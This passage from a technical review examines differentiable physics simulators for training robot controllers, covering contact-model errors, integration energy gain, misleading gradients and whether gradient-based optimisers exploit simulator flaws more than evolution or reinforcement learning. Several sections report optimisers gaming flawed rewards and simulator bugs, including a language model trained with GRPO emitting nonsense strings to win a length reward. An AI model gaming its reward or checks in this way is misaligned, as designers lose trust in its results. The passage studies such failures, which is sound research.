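Beker and colleagues accept the error because it helps the optimizer find contacts. A robot 5 mm from a box gets a small force that changes with distance, so gradient descent can use the slope to find that moving closer would push the box. They also note that the designer can make the imaginary forces as small as desired by reducing ε. But this also reduces the slope. In the example, halving ε cuts the slope at 5 mm from about 80 N/m to about 0.5 N/m. A designer can't remove the false force and keep a useful slope at a distance, but starting with strong smoothing and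 reducing it during training, as the quadruped study did, is a reasonable compromise.

Beker and colleagues compared their contact model with an established simulator, MJX, which is a version of MuJoCo. An optimiser had planned five motions in MJX in which a finger pushes a T-shaped object to a goal, and they replayed the same commands under their own model. The object measured 25 by 20 cm. With time steps of 2 milliseconds and an accurate integrator, it ended on average 1.2 cm and 11 degrees from its position in MJX. With a simple Euler integrator, the differences rose to 6.7 cm and 42 degrees. The test was hard because every motion made and broke contact at least twice and the finger could not correct its course. However, it measured only the effect of the approximation, because the optimiser had never worked with the new contact model and so could not exploit the model's forces at a distance.

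There is good evidence that some kind of smoothing helps. In *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*, Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021) planned simulated motions for pushing one box and tipping another onto its side. Both tasks started with the robot not touching the box. The planner made no progress with exact gradients. It succeeded when it averaged the derivatives over many slightly different commands, because some of these commands made the robot hit the box, which showed the effect of pushing it.

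The averaging also creates, in effect, a force at a distance, but the planner used it only to calculate the direction of improvement. It then ran each motion in the simulator without the averaging. A motion that relied on the averaged force would therefore have failed to move the box and gained nothing. When the force is part of the simulated physics, as in the model with ε, it can affect the score directly.

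### Objects dragged across a gap

Friction produces another force at a distance. In an exact model of hard contact, two bodies can't push on each other while they are moving apart. This condition makes the contact problem difficult to solve, so several simulators use a relaxation proposed by Mihai Anitescu, which turns the problem into a convex optimisation problem with reliable solvers. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) lists MuJoCo and Drake among them.

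In the relaxed model, a contact that slides at speed v_t can separate at speed μ v_t and still transmit force. The bodies drift apart until the gap reaches

gap = h μ v_t

where h is the time step. For example, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a sliding speed of 1 m/s and steps of 5 milliseconds, the gap is 4 mm. Steps of 1 millisecond reduce it to 0.8 mm. A contact that sticks has no sliding speed and therefore no gap.

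Suh, Pang and Tedrake illustrate the effect with a ball that slides along the side of a box. Under exact friction, the ball cannot affect the box once it moves slightly away, but under the relaxed law it drags the box along without touching it while it stays within a thin layer next to the box. They call the inaccuracy mild and argue that it helps with planning, because the force gets stronger as the ball moves closer, so the derivative points towards contact. They suggest that similar relaxations in MuJoCo may improve the performance of planning algorithms.

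Le Lidec and colleagues do not report a planner that exploited the dragging. They say researchers still disagree about whether the effect matters for robotics, and their own experiments suggest that it depends on the motion. They ran a walking controller for the Solo-12, a small quadruped, with several contact models. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the feet mostly stuck and the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the feet slid more often, and the robot's speed differed clearly between the relaxed and exact models.

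The gap grows with sliding speed, and the policy controls how fast the robot's feet slide. An error that is negligible in ordinary walking may be much larger in the motions an optimiser tries, so testing the simulator on ordinary motions can't rule out exploitation. Shorter time steps lower the upper bound on the gap at any given speed, but they slow the simulation.

### False obstacles and false grip

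The same relaxation can also create forces that obstruct motion. *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jin, 2024) repeats a test in which a constant force of 1 N pushes a 0.2 kg ball between two parallel plates. The ball rests on the lower plate, with 2 mm of clearance below the upper one. The friction coefficient is 0.3, the time step is 10 ms, and the ball can slide but not roll. It should accelerate steadily at about 2 m/s² without touching the upper plate.

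Under the relaxed model, the ball needs a gap of h μ v_t from each plate. The two gaps must fit into the 2 mm of clearance, so 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 × v_t can be at most 0.002 m, which limits the speed to 0.33 m/s. A real ball would pass that speed in less than 0.2 seconds, but the simulated ball can go faster only if the plates are further apart. Jin replaced the strict constraint with a spring-like force, which raised the limit but did not remove it.

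This contact model was accurate enough to control simulated robot hands. Jin used it to plan finger movements for turning and moving objects, with MuJoCo standing in for the real world, and reports an average success rate of 96.5%. The controller replanned 50 to 100 times a second from the latest state in MuJoCo, so it could correct a plan that relied on a false force before the error grew. A policy trained entirely on the approximate model gets no such correction during training. The result supports using approximate contact for planning, but it provides little evidence about whether such a policy would exploit the approximation.

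Real friction has roughly the same limit in every direction, so the possible sideways forces form a circle when plotted. Older simulators often simplify this by replacing the circle with a square, which makes the contact equations linear. The friction limit is then about 41% higher at the corners of the square than along the axes. Le Lidec and colleagues found that a cube sliding straight ahead under this approximation drifted to one side. A walking policy could in principle turn the robot so that its feet push along the diagonals and get better grip, but the study does not document a policy that exploited the error.

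Surface meshes can produce false forces even without friction. Simulators usually represent a curved or soft surface as a mesh of small flat triangles. In a method called Incremental Potential Contact, every nearby triangle, edge and corner repels an approaching point. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *No Free Slide* that these repulsions add up where several triangles meet, so a point sliding along a perfectly flat surface hits a series of bumps, which they call energy walls. They pressed a soft cube onto a frictionless floor and pushed it sideways with a constant force. It should have kept moving, but the bumps stopped it.

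Du and colleagues also tested how the bumps affect an optimiser. They placed two points on the inner and outer edges of a curved track and connected them with a spring. Gradient descent had to find the position of one point that would pull the other to a target. It got stuck in local optima created by the bumps when the track was an ordinary mesh, but reached the solution in eight steps when the surface was smooth. A finer mesh would change the spacing of the bumps but not remove them. The false forces blocked the optimiser's progress here, so it did not exploit them. They might help in another task, for example by keeping an object in place on a slippery surface, but the experiments do not include such a case.

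The evidence on the square friction limit, the relaxed contact solvers and the mesh bumps concerns the errors themselves. Their effect on training is much less clear, and Le Lidec and colleagues describe the effect of such errors on gradients as unexplored.

### Energy from nowhere

The spring-damper floor could only return energy that the robot had put into it. A simulator can also create energy through integration error, the error that comes from advancing time in finite steps. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, calculates each new position from the old velocity and each new velocity from the old position. For a mass on a spring without damping, this multiplies the total energy at every step by

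1 + (hω)²

where ω = √(k/m) is the natural frequency in radians per second. The 30 kg robot on its four springs has ω = √(48,000/30) = 40. With time steps of 5 milliseconds, its energy grows by 4% per step. A bounce lasts about 16 steps, so the robot would leave the floor with nearly twice the energy it landed with. Steps of 1 millisecond reduce the gain to about 13% per bounce, which is still far more than the 2% or so that the damper removes.

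The gain is much larger for light parts, because they vibrate faster. For a 0.3 kg part on one of the same springs, ω is 200, and the energy doubles at every 5-millisecond step. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, includes a case that fits this. Simulated creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them energy from errors in Euler integration.

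Lehman and colleagues also describe creatures that exploited coarse time steps so that the ground pushed them upward. Most simulators check for contacts only at the start of each step, so a fast foot can end up below the surface before any contact force slows it, which may explain the upward push. At 1.4 m/s and 5 milliseconds per step, a foot can sink up to 7 mm. In the example of the 30 kg robot, springs compressed by 7 mm hold 1.2 J that the landing did not supply, about 4% of the energy of a 10 cm drop.

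Both cases count as exploitation because the creatures evolved to use the error and scored better as a result. However, the optimiser was an evolutionary algorithm, which does not use derivatives of the physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in reinforcement learning, in which agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo repeatedly exploited bugs in the physics, for instance by "surfing" on top of boxes. These agents also learned from sampled outcomes rather than from derivatives of the physics.

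First-order training doesn't prevent controllers from exploiting such errors, because automatic differentiation differentiates the numerical steps that the simulator performs. If twitching a limb creates energy, the gradient includes the benefit. A better integrator helps, such as the semi-implicit Euler method that Schwarke and colleagues used for the spring-damper floor. This method updates the velocity first, then uses the new velocity to update the position. For a simple spring, its energy error stays bounded if the time step is short enough. The springs alone therefore explain the trampoline-like jumping, without energy created by numerical error.

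Controllers may also be able to exploit ordinary programming errors. *PHYFU* (2023) describes a search for bugs in physics engines, including the differentiable simulators Brax, Taichi and Nimble. A program generated test inputs and found 5,932 that triggered errors. It searched for errors and not for high reward, so this count does not measure how many of them a controller could use. The collections of stories contain real exploits, but the editors chose them because they were surprising, so they cannot be used to estimate how often exploitation happens.

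## When the simulator returns a misleading gradient

Gradient descent can produce a poor controller even when the loss covers everything the designer wants and the simulated motion is accurate, because the derivatives can still be wrong. For example, a simulator can place a bouncing ball within a few millimetres of its true position and still return a derivative with the wrong sign. Even a derivative that is exactly right for one simulated run can give no useful direction for improving the policy.

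### A bounce with the wrong sign

The standard example comes from Hu, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *DiffTaichi*. A ball moves straight down without gravity, bounces off the floor without losing speed, and moves up again. Treat it as a point with speed v and starting height y₀. In time T it travels a distance vT and uses up y₀ of that on the way down, so its final height is

y(T) = vT − y₀

The derivative with respect to the starting height is −1. A ball that starts 1 cm higher ends 1 cm lower.

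A simulator with fixed time steps of length h detects the floor only once the ball is below it. Suppose this happens at step k. The simulator then reverses the velocity, and after N steps the height is

y₀ − kvh + (N − k)vh = y₀ + (N − 2k)vh

Automatic differentiation treats k as a constant, because a very small change in y₀ does not change the step at which the overlap appears. The derivative is therefore +1. With v = 2 m/s, T = 1 s and deliberately long steps of 0.1 s, the heights are:

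| Starting height (m) | Height at detection (m) | Simulated final height (m) | Exact final height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1.15 | −0.05 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1.19 | −0.01 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 1.21 | −0.19 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 1.30 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The simulated result is a sawtooth that climbs with slope +1 and drops by 2vh each time the starting height has risen by vh. The drops produce the correct overall trend of −1, but the derivative does not include them. Shorter steps make the teeth smaller without correcting the derivative. With steps of 1 millisecond, the simulated height is never wrong by more than 4 mm, but the derivative is still +1. Engineers can find the error by comparing the results from two starting heights several teeth apart, since these differ by about the right amount.

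When Zhong and colleagues repeated the test in 2022, the derivative with respect to the initial velocity had the correct sign but only a tenth of the correct size. This follows from the formula above. The derivative with respect to the downward speed should be T, but the fixed-step simulator returns T minus twice the time of the bounce. Their ball bounced slightly before the halfway point. If it had bounced later than that, this derivative would have had the wrong sign too.

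Other contact models do not reverse the velocity in one step. With spring-like contact, the derivative with respect to starting height was −1.57 in the Warp simulator and +1 in Brax. Position-based contact, which moves an overlapping ball back to the surface, gave a derivative of almost exactly zero because the ball always restarts from floor level, which removes the small differences in its earlier height.

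### Correcting the time of impact

Hu and colleagues proposed estimating when the ball hit the floor. Dividing the overlap depth by the closing speed gives the time since impact. The simulator rewinds the ball by that time, reverses its velocity, and lets it move upward for the rest of the step. In the first row of the table, the overlap of 0.10 m corresponds to 0.05 s. With this correction, the ball ends the step 0.10 m above the floor and finishes at the exact height of 0.90 m, and the derivative becomes −1.

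The correction matters mainly for training. According to *Fast and Feature-Complete Differentiable Physics for Articulated Rigid Bodies with Contact* (2021), which presents the simulator Nimble, Hu and colleagues could return to ordinary time steps after training without harming performance. Nimble only approximates the corrected derivatives, because finding exact impact times takes a lot of computation in complex scenes.

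Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much the correction helps. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, which has a known optimal solution, a ball on a plane has to hit another ball so that the other ball is near a marked point after one second. The loss is the squared distance from that point plus a penalty on force. The lowest possible loss is 1.3965, and applying no force gives a loss of 2. Training began with a constant push, which gave a loss of about 2.06.

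| Contact formulation | Derivative for the first push (exact value −0.0009) | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Instant velocity change, corrected (three versions) | 0 to −0.0003 | Close to the best loss |
| Instant velocity change, uncorrected (two versions) | +0.0008 | Almost no push |
| Spring-like, Brax | +0.0016 | Almost no push |
| Spring-like, Warp | +0.0022 | Plausible push, but not the best loss |
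| Position-based (two versions) | +0.0003 and +0.0005 | Close to the best loss |

The controllers that hardly push show how a gradient error can go unnoticed. Their loss fell slightly and levelled off, which looks like ordinary convergence to anyone who doesn't know that a loss of 1.3965 is possible. Doing nothing is also a real local optimum, because a push too weak to reach the second ball uses effort and achieves nothing. PPO usually ends there too unless the designer adds intermediate rewards, so this outcome alone does not prove that a gradient was wrong.

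The position-based versions are harder to explain, because training came close to the optimum even though their derivative for the first push had the wrong sign. Zhong and colleagues leave open why optimisation can succeed with wrong gradients.

In a third task, a ball had to bounce and hit a target, and all nine versions brought the loss to zero. Among the versions with instant velocity change, the corrected ones bounced the ball off the floor and a wall. The uncorrected ones threw it the other way at about a quarter of the horizontal speed, so it hit only the floor. The sign of the first derivative predicted which throw each version would find. Both throws are valid solutions, and the gradient error determined which one was found. If only one had been acceptable on a real robot, the loss would not have shown whether the optimizer had found the right one.

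### Moving targets and glancing blows

A floor always pushes in the same direction, but the direction of a collision between two moving bodies depends on where they meet. Zhong, Han and colleagues (2023) showed in *Improving Gradient Computation for Differentiable Physics Simulation with Contacts* that correcting the ball's position is not enough for such collisions. The simulator calculates the direction of the push from the overlapping positions at the end of the step. If an update to the controls moves the collision to an earlier step, that direction jumps, and so does the struck ball's final position. When the researchers started training from the exact optimum, the loss jumped upward at several updates and settled at a higher value.

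They therefore also calculated the velocities after the collision from the estimated moment of impact. On a task with one collision and an optimal loss of 0.3115, training reached a loss of 0.3616 with no correction, 0.3949 with only the position corrected, and 0.3151 with both position and velocity corrected. On a task that also involved a wall, the optimal loss was 0.3737 and the corresponding results were 0.5261, 0.5841 and 0.3785. Correcting only the position was worse than correcting nothing on both tasks.

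Dutta and Dey (2026), in *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation*, found that even the combined correction fails for many collisions. Dividing depth by closing speed assumes that the gap closes at a constant rate. When a curved body strikes another at an angle, the rate changes during the step. For bodies that do not rotate, the relative error in the derivative of the impact time is approximately

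ε = v s sin β tan β / (ρ_A + ρ_B)

where v is the relative speed, s the time from impact to the end of the step, β the angle between the direction of approach and the perpendicular to the surfaces, and ρ_A and ρ_B the radii of curvature at the contact point. A flat floor has an infinite radius, so the error is zero and the bouncing ball comes out right. For a speed of 2 m/s, a delay of 5 milliseconds and radii that add up to 10 cm, the error is about 7% at 45 degrees and 56% at 80 degrees.

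Their main test was a pinball task in which a thin flipper had to knock a ball to a target. The optimiser chose when the flipper started to swing and how fast. With the 2023 correction, gradient descent did not get the ball within a millimetre of any of the 20 targets. The median miss was 7.2 cm, and for five targets the control got worse. Including the flipper's rotation in the estimate reduced the median miss to 1.2 mm, but no run found the optimal control. With exact impact times, all 20 runs found it, in a median of 144 updates.

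The flipper was 16 times as long as it was wide, which makes the error unusually large, and the exact method so far works only for ellipsoids. Still, the test explains much of the disagreement. The simple correction is exact for a ball on a flat floor, good for nearly head-on collisions, and poor for glancing ones on thin or sharply curved parts. The error shrinks in proportion to the time step.

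None of this applies directly to soft contact, where a collision lasts several time steps and there is no single moment at which to reverse the velocity. Paulus and colleagues found that shorter time steps notably reduce the errors in soft contact.

### Averages that miss a jump

An exact derivative of a collision describes how the outcome changes while the collision still happens, but not what happens if the objects miss each other. Suh and colleagues demonstrated this with a 21-parameter policy for a simulated paddle that had to bounce balls to a target. Although the simulator included the time-of-impact correction, policies trained with first-order gradients still missed many of the balls, while zeroth-order gradients produced a successful policy.

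Training usually averages over random noise in the actions, but this does not make the first-order gradient reflect the jump. Suppose a robot's foot has to clear the edge of a step, and the score is 1 if it does and 0 if it catches. The policy aims 0.5 cm below the edge, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm shifts the foot's height. About 31% of attempts succeed, and aiming higher would raise that share at a rate of 35 percentage points per centimetre.

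The first-order gradient of every attempt is zero, as it was for the billiard shot that missed. The average is therefore zero even over a million attempts, so the estimate is biased, and it has no scatter that would reveal the error. The zeroth-order estimate weights changes in score by the noise. Successful attempts all had noise above +0.5 cm, so this estimate averages to the correct value of 0.35.

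Replacing the jump with a steep slope removes the bias in theory. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a band 0.01 cm wide, the derivative inside the band is 100 per centimetre. About one attempt in 284 lands there, so the long-run average is again 0.35. But a batch of 100 attempts has a 70% chance of containing none of them, and then the estimate is exactly zero. A batch with exactly one gives an estimate of 1, almost three times too large. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. The estimator is correct on average over infinitely many samples, but most batches of realistic size give estimates that look precise and are wrong. Very stiff contact and nearly exact friction models can both cause this.

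In one experiment, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the aim is to transfer as much rotation as possible. Hitting further from the pivot transfers more, until the ball misses the bar. The derivatives from hits all point further out, and those from misses are zero, so first-order training moved the ball past the end of the bar and could not recover. Zeroth-order training stopped at a safe distance because the misses lowered the sampled scores.

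The other example involves sliding one body on top of another to move it to a goal. First-order gradients initially improved the result faster, but performance collapsed when the upper body slid off. A designer who stopped early would have preferred the first-order method.

Similar jumps may also explain the odd footholds of the quadruped trained on hard contact.

### Gradients over long horizons

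Smooth physics can also produce unusable gradients over many steps, because the Jacobians of all the steps are multiplied together. A small disturbance that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. With a factor of 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains, so the loss provides almost no information about early actions. SHAC's 32-step window would limit the growth in the first case to a factor of about 21.

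Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known account of this problem in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, though they trace it to earlier work in climate modelling. They studied Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in the Brax simulator. With the random noise held fixed, the loss changed smoothly with the policy's weights over a few time steps but became extremely uneven over more steps. Averaging over the noise made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the first-order gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, so estimating the slope of the averaged loss soon required an impractical number of samples.

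This is easier to see in one of their examples with a single variable. Take the loss

l(x) = 0.1 sin(Ωx) + (x/10)² + 0.1

The loss is a wide bowl with small ripples of angular frequency Ω. With Ω = 100, the ripples are only 0.1 high, but their slope reaches 10, while the slope of the bowl is at most 0.2 for x between −10 and 10. Averaging the loss over noise in x with a standard deviation of 0.3 removes the ripples almost completely. However, first-order samples consist almost entirely of ripple slopes, which obscure the descent direction of the bowl. Zeroth-order samples use the height of the loss, which the ripples barely change. Making the ripples finer at the same height increases the variance of the first-order estimate but does not affect the zeroth-order estimate.

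Every derivative in this example is correct. The first-order estimate is unbiased, unlike at the edge of the step, so averaging enough samples would give the correct gradient. Suh and colleagues found the same pattern with a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic. Over long horizons, its first-order gradient estimates varied more than its zeroth-order ones.

Stiff contact had a similar effect when they optimised 200 time steps of one block pushing another. First-order gradients did better with a spring constant of 10, and zeroth-order gradients did better with 1,000. They also proved an upper bound on the variance of the zeroth-order estimate. The bound grows with the number of time steps and motor commands but does not depend on how steep the dynamics are. Zeroth-order training therefore avoids this failure, but it still takes a lot of computation for robots with many joints.

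### Is bias or variance the bigger problem?

Bias and variance call for different remedies. If variance is the problem, a program can mix the two kinds of gradient and give more weight to the steadier one. With g₁ for the first-order estimate and g₀ for the zeroth-order one, the mixture is

g = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₀, with α = Var(g₀) / (Var(g₀) + Var(g₁))

This rule fails for the foot and the step. The first-order samples are all zero, so their measured variance is also zero. The rule then sets α to 1 and uses only the first-order estimate, which is wrong. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce α when the two estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

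In April 2026, Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias exists. First-order training and simple variance weighting stalled on the friction and paddle tasks. But the tolerance had to be set separately for each task, at values from 0.005 to 100 million, and with only ten samples the method sometimes discarded the first-order gradient. They instead used a test that compares the variation in scores with the variation in derivatives. In the foot example, the scores vary but the derivatives do not, so the test rejects the first-order estimate. One setting worked for all their tasks, and changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 made essentially no difference.

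In the stiff pushing task, the researchers expected biased gradients, but both methods produced weights close to those of simple variance weighting, which suggests that the stiffness caused variance rather than bias.

They then trained three standard simulated systems: a cart with a pole, the one-legged Hopper, and Ant. They raised contact stiffness to 10 times the usual value for Ant and 50 times for Hopper. Calculating the weights separately for each time step and motor command, with no test for jumps, gave the best results on both robots. Suh and colleagues' method did no better than simple variance weighting on Ant, even after tuning. On Hopper, zeroth-order gradients alone beat first-order gradients alone.

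This is good evidence that variance was the main obstacle on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about robots in general, as Shu and colleagues also caution. Even at 50 times the usual stiffness, the simulated floor is a spring whose force grows continuously, and the robots collect most of their reward gradually as they move. Tasks that depend on a single hit or miss, such as striking a ball, are closer to the cases in which Onoda and colleagues found bias. An engineer can't tell from the presence of contact alone whether the problem is variance or bias.

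### Four ways to lose a useful gradient

Shu and colleagues published a survey of differentiable simulation in November 2026 that separates four causes of poor gradients and measures each on a simulated chain of masses and springs. (They discuss impact times and bias at jumps separately.)

- **Unfinished calculations.** Many simulators find the next state by repeated approximation and stop early to save time. The gradient may then belong to the exact solution instead of the approximate one that the simulator used.
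- **Sensitivity to rounding over long horizons.** Shu and colleagues calculated the same gradient with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The two directions differed by about 38 degrees after 80 steps and 61 degrees after 320, while the loss differed by about two parts in 10,000. The size of the gradient gave no sign of trouble.
- **Amplified differences between runs.** They launched the chain between two walls many times with tiny variations. The spread of the gradients grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With a single wall, the chain bounced once and the spread stayed flat.
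- **No contact, no gradient.** When the loss measured only contact energy, the derivative was zero for the 5 of 60 launch speeds at which the chain never reached the wall.

Exploding gradients are easy to notice because they become enormous. Rounding error is harder to notice because the gradients look normal, and simulators on graphics processors commonly use 32-bit numbers, which make the error larger than 64-bit numbers would. Recalculating a few gradients at higher precision takes little compute and can reveal the error.

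The survey examines unfinished calculations in the most detail. Its chain had 24 masses joined by 23 springs, and the gradient was taken with respect to the springs' stiffness. The simulator improved its estimate of the next state in repeated sweeps along the chain, and real-time programs typically allow one to ten sweeps. In that range, for the stiffest springs, the gradient that assumed a finished calculation was 72 to 84 degrees away from the simulation's true gradient, so following it would hardly have reduced the loss. The two gradients agreed only after hundreds of sweeps. With soft springs they agreed from two sweeps on, so a check on soft material would have missed the problem.

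Shu and colleagues tested whether such errors matter by using both gradients to fit the stiffness of a shorter, softer chain. They ran 120 updates on each of 40 random problems. The table gives the median remaining loss as a percentage of the starting loss.

| Sweeps per step | Target from the same solver: true gradient | Target from the same solver: approximate gradient | Target from a finished solver: true gradient | Target from a finished solver: approximate gradient |
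|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11 | 15 | 97 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 89 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 46 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

When the same solver, also stopped early, had generated the target, the approximate gradient did clearly worse than the true gradient only at one sweep. At two sweeps it typically pointed about 59 degrees away from the true gradient, but Shu and colleagues could not establish a consistent difference in the final fit. When the target came from a finished calculation, the springs also had to compensate for the solver's error. The approximate gradient does not account for that error, and it did far worse at up to four sweeps.

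Robot designers usually choose a target, such as a walking speed or a hand position, without using the solver. The survey's closest case is a target shape that no choice of springs could reach exactly. In that case, the true gradient did better on all 40 problems at up to eight sweeps. With one sweep, the approximate gradient left 47% of the starting loss, while the true gradient left less than 0.1%. With two or more sweeps, both gradients removed more than 99.8% of the starting loss.

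These fits used much softer springs than the chain whose gradients were almost at right angles, and they adjusted material properties over only 12 time steps, so they do not show that a controller for a stiff, walking robot would tolerate errors of that size. They do support checking a gradient against small changes in the simulation as it will run, with the same number of sweeps and the same stiffness, before blaming the loss or the physics for a poor controller.

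## Whether gradient-based optimisers exploit more than other optimisers

A correct gradient helps an optimiser find any solution that lowers the loss, including those that exploit gaps in the loss or errors in the simulated physics. First-order training might therefore produce more degenerate solutions than evolution or reinforcement learning, which learn only from sampled outcomes. There are reasonable arguments for and against this, but very few experiments compare the optimisers directly.

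### Why a gradient might find more errors

Any gain from a simulator error, such as the free energy from twitching a limb, shows up in the gradient. This matters more as the number of motor commands grows. A plan for six motors over 30 time steps contains 180 commands. Suppose a simulator error slightly rewards a particular small change in each of them. One step along the gradient gains from all 180 changes. A random step of the same length changes some commands in the rewarded direction and others in the opposite direction, so its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √180, or about 13. The best of 500 random steps would gain about 23% as much as the gradient step.

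But a gradient step also collects real improvements 180 at a time, so the arithmetic shows only that first-order search is faster. First-order search would favour errors only if they differed from real improvements in some way that affected one kind of search more than the other.

### Narrow peaks and noise

Gradient-based optimisers may be better able to exploit simulator errors that increase the reward only for very precise motions. PPO has to try random variations of each action, whereas first-order training can do without them. In *Differentiable Implicit Soft-Body Physics* (2021), soft-bodied robots learned to move with a deterministic policy and a single simulation per update.

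Suppose a controller has one adjustable setting. The score is 10 on an interval 0.02 wide, where the controller exploits a simulator error, 6 on a separate interval 1 wide, where the robot does what the designer wanted, and zero everywhere else. Without noise, the best setting is in the narrow interval. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the setting, a setting at the centre of the narrow interval stays inside it only 8% of the time, so its average score is about 0.8. A setting at the centre of the wide interval almost never leaves it and still averages about 6. Noisy search therefore favours the intended behaviour in this example.

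This protection depends on the amount of noise and the width of the peak. If the standard deviation falls to 0.01, the peak averages 6.8 and again beats the plateau. Many PPO programs let the noise shrink during training, which weakens the protection. Even with a standard deviation of 0.1, any peak worth 10 and wider than about 0.17 beats the plateau. A robot can bounce on a springy floor with many different timings and leg positions, so this exploit is probably broad enough that noise would do little to discourage it.

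The example also does not show which solution an optimiser will reach. The score is flat around the peak, so there is no gradient towards it from a distance. Even if the peak had sloping sides, a random starting point would be 50 times more likely to fall on the plateau than on the peak.

First-order training often uses noise too. If the score has no jumps, the two kinds of gradient then have the same average. With enough samples, both methods would take the same steps and reach the same solution, degenerate or not. Any difference in how often they exploit errors must come from the amount of noise, jumps in the score, sampling error, or how far each method gets in the available computing time.

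Experiments on language models provide some evidence that the type of noise matters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions briefly, with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. They compared GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples each word at random, with evolution strategies, which add noise to the model's weights. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to the original model. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without the penalty or the nonsense. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies optimise the average score of many similar models, and models similar to one that cheats rarely score well too.

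Neither method differentiates a simulator, so the experiment supports only the argument about noise. Noise in the weights does not guarantee that an optimiser will avoid exploits, either. Lehman and colleagues describe a team at the University of Freiburg that used evolution strategies to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The trained player found a previously unknown bug that let it keep collecting points after finishing the first level, which raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

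### Two comparisons with opposite results

The closest thing to a direct test uses learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to predict motion. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) compares two planners on Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with the same network and reward for both. One is Adam, a common form of gradient descent. The other is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries random action sequences, keeps the best ones and samples the next batch near them.

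With a network trained on five episodes, both planners, Adam and CEM, found motions that the network scored too highly, but Adam exploited the network's errors more. On a simple cart with a pole, neither planner exploited the network noticeably. Boney and colleagues then used networks trained on 300 episodes and had the planners replan after every action. CEM achieved an average return of 10,955 on Half-cheetah, while Adam failed completely because its actions drove the robot into unstable states. With a penalty for motions unlike those in the training data, Adam reached 12,796 and CEM 12,967.

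This is the best available evidence that gradients make exploitation worse. However, the second test favoured CEM, because CEM had also planned the motions in the 300 training episodes, so the networks had already seen the kind of motion it proposes. Learned simulators also tend to be least accurate on unfamiliar motions, whereas a hand-written simulator's errors come from sources such as its contact law and time step.

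Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, got the opposite result when they designed shapes to guide flowing water. They ran gradient descent and CEM on the same learned simulator, then scored the designs in the conventional simulator that stood in for reality. On three two-dimensional tasks, the designs from gradient descent scored 16 to 119% higher than those from CEM. They also scored 4 to 38% higher than designs CEM optimised directly in the conventional simulator. On a landscape with 625 adjustable heights, CEM did 30 to 85 times worse than gradient descent.

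If gradient descent had mainly exploited the network's errors, its designs would have done badly in the conventional simulator. It may still have exploited some errors, since better search could have more than made up for the harm. Allen and colleagues suspect that adding noise while training the network made its gradients smoother. That could explain part of the difference from Half-cheetah, and would mean that the model's smoothness matters at least as much as the choice of optimiser.

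### Exploits found without derivatives

Evolutionary algorithms have a long record of exploiting losses and simulators. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures to maximise their average speed over ten seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep moving. Degrave and colleagues later used nearly the same score with first-order gradients and got their somersaulting quadruped. Neither loss penalised somersaulting, and this omission led to similar behaviour under two very different optimisers.

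In another case, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots that exploited coarse time steps. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, which were simulated with the longest steps. With steps that long, the push from the ground made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to set a minimum body size, increase the damping at the ground and change how the simulator chose its time step.

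In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Very large forces overflowed the computer's number format and sometimes came out as zero. Evolution quickly found controllers that braked hard enough to cause this, and they got perfect scores for putting no stress on the aircraft or pilot. First-order training would probably have missed this exploit, because the penalty grows with the force right up to the overflow, so gradient descent would reduce the force. A method that tries large random changes can jump past the range of forces with high penalties.

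Reinforcement learning also exploits flaws, even without derivatives of the physics. The hide-and-seek agents surfed on boxes, and a PPO policy kept its feet on the ground in a jumping task.

These cases show that exploitation does not require derivatives, but they cannot show which optimiser exploits simulators most. Lehman and colleagues add that researchers usually fix such problems and publish only the final experiments, so most failures go unreported. Most failures in work with differentiable simulators probably go unreported too.

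### Stronger optimisation of a flawed reward

First-order gradients could also increase exploitation indirectly by making the optimiser stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how stronger optimisation affects agents trained on flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, and used a separate true reward to measure what the designer wanted. All the agents used reinforcement learning methods that do not differentiate the simulation.

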